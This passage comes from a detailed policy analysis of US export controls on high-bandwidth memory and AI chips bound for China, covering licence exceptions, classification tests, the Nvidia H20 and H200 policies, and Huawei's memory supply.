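It is also unclear what an exporter should do about a discrepancy of less than 1 percent. The exporter has to confirm that the two numbers match, which it cannot truthfully do if even one stack is missing, yet a discrepancy this small raises no red flag. BIS probably meant the 1 percent as a tolerance. Across a million stacks, that would allow 10,000 to go missing, enough for 2,500 chips with four stacks each. The density limit reduces the harm, since the missing memory would be HBM2 or older.

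### What a Chinese chip designer can buy

A company in Shanghai that is not on the Entity List can use the exception to buy HBM2 for a chip below the processor thresholds, such as a network chip or a modest AI processor, because BIS did not restrict the exception to American or allied designers. A licence application for the same sale would face a presumption of denial.

The exception can also apply when the designer has its packaging done outside China. BIS lists the exception among the few available for shipments to Chinese companies in other countries. The designer does not have to buy the memory directly in this case, because that requirement covers only memory going to Macau or a D:5 country. But the ban on shipping to distributors still applies.

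When BIS introduced the exception, it emphasised the benefit to American and allied companies, which would not have to wait for a licence to continue business that raised no security concern. It could also accept a Chinese customer because it was concerned about HBM as a separate product, and considered the controls on finished chips sufficient once the memory was inside one. A Chinese company could generally import chips below the processor thresholds from foreign suppliers anyway, so letting it design a similar chip and buy the HBM2 adds little to what it can already get, provided that the memory really ends up in that chip.

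This reasoning is weaker for chips that run language models. The exception limits the density of each stack but not the number of stacks in a chip. Eight ordinary HBM2 stacks have a combined bandwidth of 2,048 GB/s, the same as one HBM4 stack, and can hold 64 GB. A language model with 30 billion 16-bit weights takes up 60 GB, so it would fit. The chip could read the whole model in 29 milliseconds, so it could generate up to 34 tokens per second for a single user. That takes about 2 trillion operations per second, far below the processor thresholds.

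Designers can't avoid the main control by using more, smaller stacks, but under the exception they can use more stacks to make up for older memory, though this takes more area. Eight HBM2 stacks cover 736 square millimetres, about five times the area of the HBM4 stack they match. Serving many users at once also requires much more arithmetic, so the processor thresholds begin to limit the chip. The exception is therefore more useful for a small AI server than for a large data centre.

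### The Temporary General License

A general licence authorises a type of transaction for anyone who meets its terms, so the shipper does not have to apply for an individual licence. Since 2023, General Order No. 4 had included a temporary general licence for foreign companies that assembled or tested advanced processors in China for customers elsewhere. BIS added HBM to that licence in December 2024 to give companies time to adjust to the new control.

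This licence had no density limit. A Korean-owned plant in China could use it to receive HBM3E, which License Exception HBM excludes. But the licence was strict about who did the work and who got the result:

- The plant could be in Macau or a D:5 country, but neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent could be.
- The work had to be integration, assembly, inspection, testing, quality assurance or distribution.
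- The ultimate user had to be outside Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless its country was also in A:5 or A:6, and could not belong to a company based in Macau or a D:5 country.

BIS introduced these terms with "either of the following" but joined them with "and". Its explanation in the same document makes clear that both the plant and the ultimate user must qualify. The Korean-owned plant could therefore join HBM3E to a processor for an American data centre, but not for a Chinese cloud company.

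BIS set easier terms for consumer products because some consumer electronics can contain HBM. Once the plant had built the memory into another product, that product could go to any country, including China, unless it was one of the advanced processors or computers on the licence's own list. A graphics card for video games would plausibly qualify if its processor was below the thresholds. Anyone who later exported the product still had to check whether it needed a licence under its own classification.

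The General Order's older terms, which BIS left unchanged when it added HBM, also applied. A company could not use the licence if a party to the deal was on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, a separate register of foreign military buyers. A foreign-owned plant also could not use it to make a listed processor at the direction of a Chinese company.

As BIS issued it in December 2024, the licence had a basic drafting error. It removed only the licence requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii), which covers processors and expressly excludes HBM. Read literally, it left in place the requirement for HBM, which is in section 742.6(a)(6)(i)(B).

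BIS obviously did not intend this, but other agencies treated the permission as valid. The Census Bureau, which collects export declarations, told American exporters in *REVISION BIS LICENSE TYPE C65* that the filing code for the licence now included HBM. Its notice also mentioned software and technology for HBM, although BIS had listed only the memory. An exporter who relied on the notice to send production instructions to China would have exceeded what the regulation allowed.

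### When the Temporary General License ended

In the introduction to the December 2024 rule, BIS described the HBM licence as valid for "one year (December 31, 2026)", but that date was two years after companies had to start complying with the HBM control. The regulatory text, which takes precedence over the introduction, gives only the date, so BIS evidently meant the licence to last until the end of 2026.

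An older instruction overrode that date. In its October 2023 rule *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, BIS (2023) had ordered the removal of all of General Order No. 4 on 1 January 2026. This made sense at the time because every permission in the order was due to expire the day before. When BIS gave HBM and some chipmaking equipment a later expiry date in 2024, it rewrote parts of the order but did not cancel the removal.

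The change took effect on schedule, according to eCFR's *Recent Changes* (2026), the official log of updates to the online regulations. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736*, a copy of the General Orders current to May 2026, shows only the word "Reserved" where General Order No. 4 used to be.

BIS appears not to have planned this, because other regulations still depend on the deleted text. License Exception HBM still refers to the Temporary General License, and General Order No. 6, which concerns other chip and quantum technologies, still relies on the deleted list of items. BIS could have used its rule of 19 November 2026 to repair the gap, but it amended ten other parts of the EAR and left part 736, which contains the General Orders, unchanged. It did not restore or extend the licence.

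A company that relied on the temporary licence during 2026 could argue that the December 2024 rule was BIS's later and more specific decision, so the permission remained valid until its stated end date of 31 December 2026. But BIS never withdrew the instruction to remove the licence, and the company would be relying on a paragraph that no longer appears in the regulations. Applying for an ordinary licence would have been safer. BIS presumes approval for foreign-owned plants in China, the plants the temporary licence was meant to help.

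The removal of the Temporary General License also narrowed License Exception HBM. A part finished by a trusted packager could exceed the processor thresholds only where that licence allowed the packaging. Now the finished part has to stay below the thresholds, whoever packages it.

### Exceptions written for processors

In December 2024, BIS made HBM ineligible for its two older licence exceptions for advanced chips. Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) allows certain processors to go to Macau, D:5 countries and companies based there. Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) allows them to go to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, and to be transferred within Macau and D:5 countries. Neither exception covers data-centre processors that meet the parameters of 3A090.a.

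BIS excluded HBM shipped on its own from NAC and ACA because of the risk of diversion. A processor that qualifies for NAC has a fixed performance, so BIS knows roughly what a buyer can do with it, but a separate HBM stack could go into a weak chip or a very powerful one. If the HBM is already inside a processor that qualifies for NAC or ACA, the exporter can use the exception for the whole chip.

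The exclusion from ACA matters less than the exclusion from NAC, because HBM generally needs no licence for countries in D:1 and D:4 that are outside D:5. The ACA exclusion mainly stops companies within China from using ACA to pass loose stacks to each other.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a newer exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM). Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept ACM when it rescinded most of that rule in November 2026. ACM is unlikely to help anyone selling HBM, because that rule's worldwide licence requirement never included 3A090.c. A company sending HBM to an unrelated factory in Mexico, for example, has no licence requirement for ACM to remove.

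ACM, the exception for manufacturing, probably does not cover HBM going to China, which needs a licence. If it did, sellers could use it to bypass the density limit and the counting of stacks that BIS had imposed a month before it created ACM. BIS is unlikely to have undone its own safeguards so soon without drawing attention to the change. Sellers should therefore treat ACM as unavailable for these shipments unless BIS confirms otherwise in writing.

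## When the memory is already packaged with a processor

Once a packaging company has joined HBM to a processor, BIS stops treating the memory as a separate item. It classifies the finished part mainly by how fast it calculates, and the basic thresholds do not depend on how much memory it contains. A Chinese company that cannot buy HBM3 separately may still be able to buy a processor with 96 GB of it. Since 2025 BIS has partly closed this gap by limiting the memory bandwidth of some finished chips.

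### The dominant-function and base-die tests

The technical note to 3A090.c contains two tests for HBM that comes with logic, meaning circuits that process or control data instead of storing it. Under the dominant-function test, 3A090.c does not apply to a package that holds both HBM and a logic chip if the package's "dominant function" is processing. Under the base-die test, the entry still covers HBM that is permanently fixed to a logic chip designed as a control interface and containing a physical layer (PHY), the circuits that send and receive the electrical signals.

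BIS needed the base-die test because every HBM stack contains some logic. Without the test, a manufacturer could have called any stack a package of memory and logic and argued about which was dominant.

An ordinary HBM3E stack is an easy case. Its base die is only an interface, so the stack stays in 3A090.c.

An AI accelerator, a processor specialised for AI calculations, is just as easy to classify. The Nvidia Hopper package that TechInsights took apart holds six HBM3 stacks, but its purpose is to calculate, so it is outside 3A090.c and BIS judges it as a processor.

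The Hopper package would fall outside the memory control even without this exclusion, because its bandwidth density, measured over the whole package, is only about 1.5 GB/s per square millimetre. The exclusion will matter more as processors move to HBM4. Eight HBM4 stacks deliver 16,384 GB/s, so a package containing them would have to measure more than 90 millimetres on each side to stay at or below the limit of 2.

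An HBM4 stack with a custom base die is harder to classify. If the customer moves only parts of the memory controller into the base die, the die is still a control interface and the stack is still controlled. But a base die made with a logic process can also hold arithmetic units that operate on data before it reaches the main processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists "in-memory processors" among the chips that the processor paragraphs can cover, so a manufacturer could argue that such a stack is a processor.

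Suppose the base die can perform 20 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If the stack were classified as a processor, it would score 160 on the scale BIS uses, a tenth of the lowest threshold, and neither processor paragraph would cover it. If it were classified as memory, exporting it to China would require a licence, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial to applications for Chinese buyers.

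BIS has not defined "dominant function" or said whether to judge it by area, power use, cost or something else. This stack is still better read as memory, because customers would buy it to store data and deliver it quickly to another chip. If designers keep moving work into the base die, the stack will at some point stop being primarily memory, and the note provides no way to tell when.

Some network chips use HBM to hold data briefly while they direct traffic, and a lawyer could dispute whether moving data counts as processing. BIS probably meant "processing" to include moving data, since it contrasted the term with a mere memory interface. A company selling such a chip to China would still be wise to ask for a written classification if the chip's package has a bandwidth density above 2.

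### Servers and other equipment

Many products that contain AI chips are classified mainly under another entry on the control list. A server with built-in encryption, for example, may fall under 5A002, the entry for encryption equipment. To keep such products under the AI controls, BIS added paragraphs labelled ".z" to several entries. A product falls under one of these paragraphs if it contains a chip that meets the processor thresholds, and it then needs a licence for much the same destinations as the chip.

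HBM does not count towards a .z classification. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that once HBM is part of a larger product, licensing should depend on that product's classification. Otherwise, a router with one HBM stack in its network chip could have needed the same licences as an AI server.

BIS also cited an older principle, in section 770.2(b) of the EAR, that the licence for a complete machine normally covers the parts inside it. The principle has a proviso about parts built into a machine to evade a licence requirement. That proviso is relevant to the dispute over packages with very little logic, but BIS did not repeat it in the note on HBM.

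### How BIS measures a processor

For a part outside 3A090.c, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add calculations the chip can do per second, in trillions. Manufacturers usually count each of these as two operations, so the TPP is normally the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

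If the result differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Many AI chips can skip some zeros in a calculation, which lets the manufacturer advertise a higher speed, but BIS uses the speed without this shortcut.

The second measure is performance density, the TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies. It makes it harder for a buyer to replace one controlled processor with several small ones, much as bandwidth density does for memory. The February 2025 text of the entry from the Bureau of Industry and Security combines the two measures in four ways:

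| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt unless their TPP is at least 4,800. This keeps most gaming graphics cards outside the entry.

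None of the four combinations includes memory, so a designer who has to reduce a chip's TPP for the Chinese market can keep all of its HBM.

### The Nvidia H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS adopted these thresholds in 2023. TechNode (2024) gives the chip's speed as 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second (148 teraflops), so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. That is 32 below the 2,400 at which a chip with a moderate performance density needs a licence.

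The H20 also had to stay under the performance density limits. Its TPP of 2,368 and Nvidia's 814-square-millimetre Hopper die give a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. With a logic die of 740 square millimetres or less, it would have fallen into 3A090.b. The H20 was therefore outside both processor paragraphs, although it was plainly a data-centre AI chip.

The H20 carried 96 GB of HBM3 with a total bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, as much as five HBM3 stacks deliver at the standard's full speed. The H100, the full-strength Hopper processor that BIS had barred from China, has about 3,350 GB/s. Nvidia had given the H20 a fifth more memory bandwidth than the H100 while cutting its arithmetic speed by 85 percent.

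This was a good trade for running language models. When the H20 generates text for one user, its memory limits it to about 4 trillion operations per second, less than 3 percent of its rated speed, so the lost arithmetic capacity doesn't slow the response. If the model fits in its memory, the H20 can answer a single user faster than the H100. The H100 remains much faster for training or for serving many users at once.

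Intel made the same choice. TechNode reports that the Chinese versions of its Gaudi 3 accelerator also run at 148 teraflops, down from 1,835 for the original. They keep the original's 128 GB of HBM2E and its memory bandwidth of 3,700 GB/s.

The HBM control did not stop the H20 at any stage. A Korean company could send the stacks to TSMC in Taiwan without a licence, because Taiwan is not in D:5 and the customer was Nvidia, an American company. TSMC then joined them to the processor. The finished part was outside 3A090.c because its dominant function was processing, and it was too slow at arithmetic to fall under 3A090.a or .b. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025. That quarter began almost a month after companies had to comply with the HBM control.

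These H20 sales gave Chinese companies a lot of the memory bandwidth that BIS considered critical to AI. They did not directly help China make its own AI chips, because the H20's memory came attached to an American processor and Huawei had no practical use for it.

### The April 2025 licence requirement

In April 2025 the US government began to restrict finished chips because of their memory. According to a securities filing by Nvidia, the government told the company on 9 April that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, to other D:5 countries, or to companies based in any of them. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips), or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

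Nvidia's filing contains no figures for these limits. They became public through Intel, which told its Chinese customers which of its chips would need a licence. According to a Financial Times report carried in The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, a chip needs one if it reaches any of the following:

- 1,400 GB/s of total DRAM bandwidth;
- 1,100 GB/s of input-output bandwidth;
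- 1,700 GB/s for the two together.

The combined limit stops a designer from staying just under both of the others, since 1,399 and 1,099 add up to almost 2,500.

The DRAM limit is low for a chip with HBM. Two HBM3 stacks at full speed exceed it, and so does a single HBM4 stack. A graphics card with 384 data lines running at 24 gigabits per second each reaches only 1,152 GB/s, so the limit mostly separates chips with HBM from chips with graphics memory.

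Nvidia's and Intel's descriptions of the requirement differ slightly. Nvidia said it covered chips that achieve the H20's bandwidth, which would set the memory limit at about 4,000 GB/s. The Chinese version of Gaudi 3, at 3,700 GB/s, would fall below that limit on memory bandwidth alone, yet Intel told customers that the chip needed a licence. Perhaps Nvidia described the requirement loosely, or the two companies received different terms. Intel's numbers are more useful because they are specific, but we have them only second-hand.

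The government imposed the requirement by notifying companies instead of amending the thresholds in 3A090. A company that has not received a notice therefore has no published number to check its chip against. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* reports that the restriction also applied to AMD's MI308, another processor for the Chinese market.

Nvidia first expected the H20 restriction to result in a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and later recorded $4.5 billion. The restriction did not last long in its strictest form. By the summer, according to Fortune (2025), the Trump administration had signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of its trade truce with China. Because the restriction was a licence requirement, the government could relax it by granting licences, without changing any rule.

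### The January 2026 policy for H200-class chips

The next change allowed much faster processors to go to China but put a memory limit into the published regulations. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would permit sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25 percent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security did this in January 2026 by promising case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. JD Supra defines the second figure as the combined memory bandwidth between the chip and its DRAM.

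The table compares the chips on both measures. The figures for the H200 and MI325X come from their makers' published specifications.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (teraflops) | TPP | HBM (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 |
| Intel Gaudi 3, Chinese versions | 148 | 2,368 | 128 | 3,700 |
| Intel Gaudi 3, original | 1,835 | 29,360 | 128 | 3,700 |
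| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 141 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 256 | 6,000 |

Both limits are slightly above the MI325X's specifications, so BIS seems to have set them to fit products it had already decided to allow. The arithmetic limit is tighter for these chips. The MI325X is within half a percent of 21,000 but has 8 percent to spare on memory. The memory limit constrains designs with a modest processor and a lot of HBM, which stops a manufacturer from using newer memory to make up for slower arithmetic. Nvidia's B100, with eight stacks of HBM3E, exceeds the memory limit.

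BIS did not limit memory capacity. An applicant has to state how much DRAM is in the package, but a chip with 256 GB gets the same review as one with 141 GB.

The policy also requires the product to have already been on sale in the United States. The applicant must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The buyer has to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. An independent American laboratory must test samples from the shipment, including for memory bandwidth, before it leaves the country.

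Only exports from the United States qualify. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still presumes denial for shipments directly from Taiwan to China. The chips must therefore enter the United States first, where the laboratory can test them and the government can collect its 25 percent as a tariff.

In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the policy, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Grunewald and Akula argue that the HBM control supports this strategy by limiting Chinese alternatives. They add that the H200 gives Chinese companies much more memory bandwidth than domestic processors do, without requiring them to import any HBM separately.

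### What has reached China

BIS has allowed far more of these chips than China has accepted. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By then the Chinese government was also deciding on imports case by case. It required the companies to keep most of their US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

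Holding the chips in Hong Kong satisfies both governments, because BIS treats it as part of China and Beijing does not count it as the mainland. About 600,000 H200 chips are waiting there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. At six stacks per chip, they would contain about 3.6 million stacks of HBM3E. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips.

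The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be only $4,000 per chip if it covered all 600,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no plans to resume. The decision was Nvidia's. BIS announced no change to the January review policy when it issued its new chip rule that week, so an American company can still apply to sell an H200-class chip to a customer in China. The main obstacle is now the Chinese government, which wants to reduce the country's dependence on American technology.

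### The foundry rule's HBM condition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also uses HBM as a clue to what a chip is for. A foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, often must rely on the customer for a chip's performance figures. In January 2025, BIS wrote that some customers misstated these figures to get chips they could not legally buy. It also warned that a foundry might make a harmless-looking die that someone else later packaged into a powerful processor.

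BIS responded by shifting the burden of proof to the exporter. A foundry or packaging company that exports a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with non-planar transistors, must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. Unless it overcomes that presumption, it must follow the licence rules for the most advanced processors.

It can do so by relying on a data sheet from a designer that BIS trusts. BIS initially approved 33 designers by name, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and created a second category for designers from Taiwan and partner countries who agree to report more information. Nvidia expected no effect on its business because it was on the approved list.

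The other way is to count transistors. A foundry that packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or an approved packaging company, can certify that the finished part has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For a quick estimate, it multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre.

The limit for parts without HBM rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, while the limit for parts with HBM stays at 30 billion.

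A logic die of 230 square millimetres, made with a process that fits 140 million transistors into each square millimetre, has about 32 billion transistors. In December 2026 it fails the test with or without HBM. From 1 January 2027 the packager can clear it if the finished part has no HBM, but a part with any HBM will still need a trusted designer's data sheet or a licence.

The text gives a limit for 2027 and another for 2029 onwards, but none for 2028. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to last for two years, but on a literal reading, the limit for parts without HBM would fall back to 30 billion in 2028.

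The stricter treatment makes sense as a way to sort chips by purpose. Ordinary phone and computer processors gain transistors every few years, so a fixed transistor limit would catch more and more of them. But they rarely use HBM, while almost every data-centre AI chip does. In 2023, BIS had already told foundries to treat a part with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. It lowered that number after finding that chips with fewer than 50 billion could also exceed the processor thresholds.

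In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the presumption harder to overcome. Morrison Foerster reports that foundries and packagers now have fewer options for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. BIS said the change was aimed at designers in places subject to a licence requirement for advanced chips. A low transistor count may no longer be enough to overcome the presumption for these designers' chips.

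### The dispute over packages with little logic

The exclusion for finished processors might leave a loophole. Someone could join controlled memory to a minor logic chip, call the result a processor, and ship it to China as an ordinary product. The buyer might then recover the memory.

Grunewald and Akula write that several Taiwanese companies reportedly did something like this with Samsung HBM in late 2024 and early 2025. They also cite SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, which believes the trade has been contained because the companies' revenues have returned to normal. That is reasonable evidence that those companies stopped, but it would not reveal a similar trade through other firms. In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula were still asking BIS to investigate whether the suppliers had knowingly broken the rules, so the public record consists of reporting and inferences from revenue,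 with no official finding.

Such packages were probably never legal. Processing is not the dominant function of a package full of fast memory if its processor does almost no useful work. If the package's bandwidth density is above 2, the better reading is that 3A090.c still covers it. A seller who knows that the customer plans to remove the memory would have an even weaker case.

But the wording gives an honest supplier little help in recognising the problem. BIS set no minimum amount of processing. It mentioned permanent attachment only in the base-die test, so the rule does not expressly require a package to be hard to take apart to count as a processor. The foundry rule does not fill this gap, because a minor logic chip has far fewer than 30 billion transistors and may come from an older process that the rule does not cover.

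In the December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that once the memory is inside a finished part, the controls on that part are "sufficient". For a real AI accelerator, this is persuasive with regard to diversion, because an H200 is worth more whole than as a source of used memory, and removing stacks from an interposer can easily ruin them. The argument fails for a package whose only valuable part is the memory, because the thresholds apply to the processor.

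The argument also assumes that arithmetic speed is a good enough measure of a finished chip, but the government soon acted as if it were not. Four months after BIS published the December 2024 rule, the government required a licence for the H20 because of its bandwidth, and the January 2026 policy has a memory limit alongside the TPP limit. These limits also help with packages that contain little logic, since two HBM3 stacks are enough to exceed the 1,400 GB/s limit that Intel reported. But a small supplier that never received a notice may not know about that limit.

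Grunewald and Akula propose that BIS issue a formal warning to chipmakers, packaging companies and other sellers about orders for HBM in packages that make it easy to remove. This would place little burden on legitimate companies and make it harder for anyone who ignored the warning to claim ignorance later. BIS could go further and require a minimum ratio of processing power to memory bandwidth, which suppliers could check. But network chips can have a good reason to combine fast memory with little processing power, and a single ratio would put many of them back under the memory control unless BIS exempted them separately.

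## What the control has achieved and what it leaves open

BIS introduced the control to slow China's attempts to make advanced AI chips at home. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of such chips, has made more of them every year since. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The research group Epoch AI expects 1.5 million for 2026. However, Huawei built most of its 2025 processors with memory it had bought before the control applied, and half of the 2026 processors contain no HBM, so the rising totals don't by themselves show that the control failed.

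### The memory in Huawei's processors

Epoch AI estimated how many processors each source of memory could support in 2026 and added the results.

| Processor | Source of its memory | Units in 2026 | Bandwidth per processor (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary low-power DRAM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung HBM left over from 2024 | 430,000 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 4,000 |
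| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 4,000 |

The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations, but the parts are less certain. The 950PR figure is a shipping plan that Tom's Hardware reported. Epoch AI estimated smuggling by treating two Samsung distributors' revenue above its usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, then converting that revenue to memory at $15 per gigabyte. This method would count a legitimate rise in sales as smuggling, and Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

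The 1.5 million Ascend chips equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in arithmetic speed. That is less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, or 6 percent at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

The 950PR is the best evidence that a shortage of HBM changed what Huawei builds. It has as much memory as the 910C, Huawei's leading processor in 2025, but half the bandwidth. Huawei designed it for processing the prompt, the first phase of running a language model and the one in which bandwidth matters least. The 950DT, which Huawei intends for generating text, combines the same logic dies with HBM. Epoch AI attributes the 950PR's design to Huawei having little HBM but being able to get plenty of ordinary memory from CXMT.

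Cost may also be part of the explanation. Nvidia, which buys more HBM than anyone, also sells the RTX Pro 6000, a processor whose graphics memory runs at 1,600 GB/s, because cheaper memory is good enough for reading prompts. HBM has also become scarce everywhere, and Nvidia is cutting the memory in next year's flagship. Without the control, Huawei would have had to compete with Nvidia for Korean HBM in 2026. It might have built something like the 950PR anyway, though the chip probably would not have made up half of its output.

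Huawei was constrained by its supply of logic dies as well as memory. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck at a time when Huawei had a stock of more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, which it had acquired by getting around export controls. Each 910C uses two, so the stock was enough for about 1.45 million processors. SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months. Huawei's newer processors depend on SMIC. For the 950, Huawei shrank each logic die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC loses too many large dies to defects.

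With unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more processors, but only as many as SMIC could supply with logic dies. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, a critic who wants tighter controls claims that SMIC could make enough dies for millions of Ascends even if only 20 percent of its dies worked. If so, the lack of memory is preventing Huawei from making a large part of its potential output. This claim is much rougher than the estimates of memory supply.

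### What the early purchases cost

Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before they lost access. According to Grunewald and Akula, Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million of them from Samsung during the nine months when US officials were signalling that a control was coming. Huawei and other companies bought the remaining 7 million, probably worth over $1 billion, in the month between the announcement and the compliance date.

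Epoch AI worked out how long this stock would last. It assumed that each stack held 16 GB, that 80 percent went to Huawei, and that 80 percent of packaged processors worked:

- Huawei's share: 13 million × 80 percent = 10.4 million stacks
- Used in late 2024 and 2025, for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight: 7.6 million stacks, including losses
- Left at the start of 2026: 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs

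Epoch AI adds another 150,000 910Cs to its 2026 estimate because Huawei probably used some smuggled memory in 2025 and so saved enough of its stock to make them. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out during 2026. Early purchases therefore delayed most of the control's effect on Huawei's production by more than a year.

Stockpiling weakened the control most in the final month, when Chinese companies had four weeks' notice of the deadline and bought 7 million stacks of HBM. Those stacks held 112 million gigabytes, almost five times the 23 million or so in the 240,000 Huawei processors that Epoch AI expects Chinese-made HBM to support in 2026. At the pace of the previous nine months, which already included some stockpiling, Chinese companies would have bought fewer than 700,000 stacks in a month, so at least nine-tenths of the 7 million look like a rush to beat the deadline.

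BIS extended the window slightly with a savings clause for shipments already on their way. Stacks aboard a carrier on 6 January 2025 under an actual order could still travel without a licence if they arrived by 3 February.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it staggered the compliance dates to give companies time to classify their products and prepare. That is a fair reason for the chipmaking tools in the same rule, which BIS defined by long lists of technical properties, but a weak one for HBM. Only three companies sold HBM in quantity, and BIS wrote that every stack in production exceeded the threshold, so Samsung had little to work out before it could stop shipping.

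The stock consisted mostly of HBM2E in eight-layer stacks, which don't provide the capacity or bandwidth that the 950DT needs. Huawei could use it to keep making the 910C but not the newer 950DT.

### How much HBM China can make

Once the stock is gone, Huawei will depend on Chinese factories and smugglers. In February 2026 Grunewald and Akula estimated that Chinese companies could make about 7 million units of HBM during the year, mostly HBM3, enough for 600,000 processors comparable to the H100. They call the units "dies", but their figures are consistent only if the units are whole stacks. At eight stacks per processor, 7 million stacks are enough for 875,000 processors, of which 70 percent, or 612,500, would work.

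Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 processors with four stacks each, plus the memory it assigns to other Chinese designers, implies about 1.2 million stacks in working processors, compared with 4.9 million for Grunewald and Akula. Both estimates start from the expansion of CXMT's factories, but Epoch AI adjusted for time in two ways. It assumed that CXMT would reach SemiAnalysis's capacity estimate for each year only at the end of that year, and it allowed five months for a wafer to become part of a finished processor. These adjustments cut its 2026 figure to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, which is about the ratio between the two estimates.

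Later reports support the lower figure, or one lower still. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes CXMT making small quantities of HBM3E. In late October, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported that CXMT planned to begin production with only 20 to 30 percent of its stacks usable. On 25 November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping HBM of its own without naming the source. Huawei's supply could come from CXMT's early output, smuggled stacks or both.

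CXMT plans to grow quickly, and SemiAnalysis expects it to go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would still be about 1 percent of Nvidia's by arithmetic speed and about 3 percent by memory bandwidth.

Those percentages are low partly because Nvidia is growing too. In absolute terms, the total memory bandwidth of processors Huawei could make with Chinese HBM would rise ninefold between 2026 and 2028. Whether the control has met BIS's goal of slowing China's production depends on what Huawei is compared with. Huawei is far behind Nvidia and will probably remain so, but it would be making many more AI processors from domestic parts than when the control began.

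Epoch AI also expects Huawei's memory shortage to matter less over time. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's arithmetic speed per gigabyte of memory to rise from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's. By 2028, Huawei's weaker processors would hold it back nearly as much as its lack of memory.

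### Controls on the tools for stacking memory

In the same rule, BIS tried to prevent Chinese companies from replacing imported HBM with their own. It added two kinds of machine for etching through-silicon vias to the control list.

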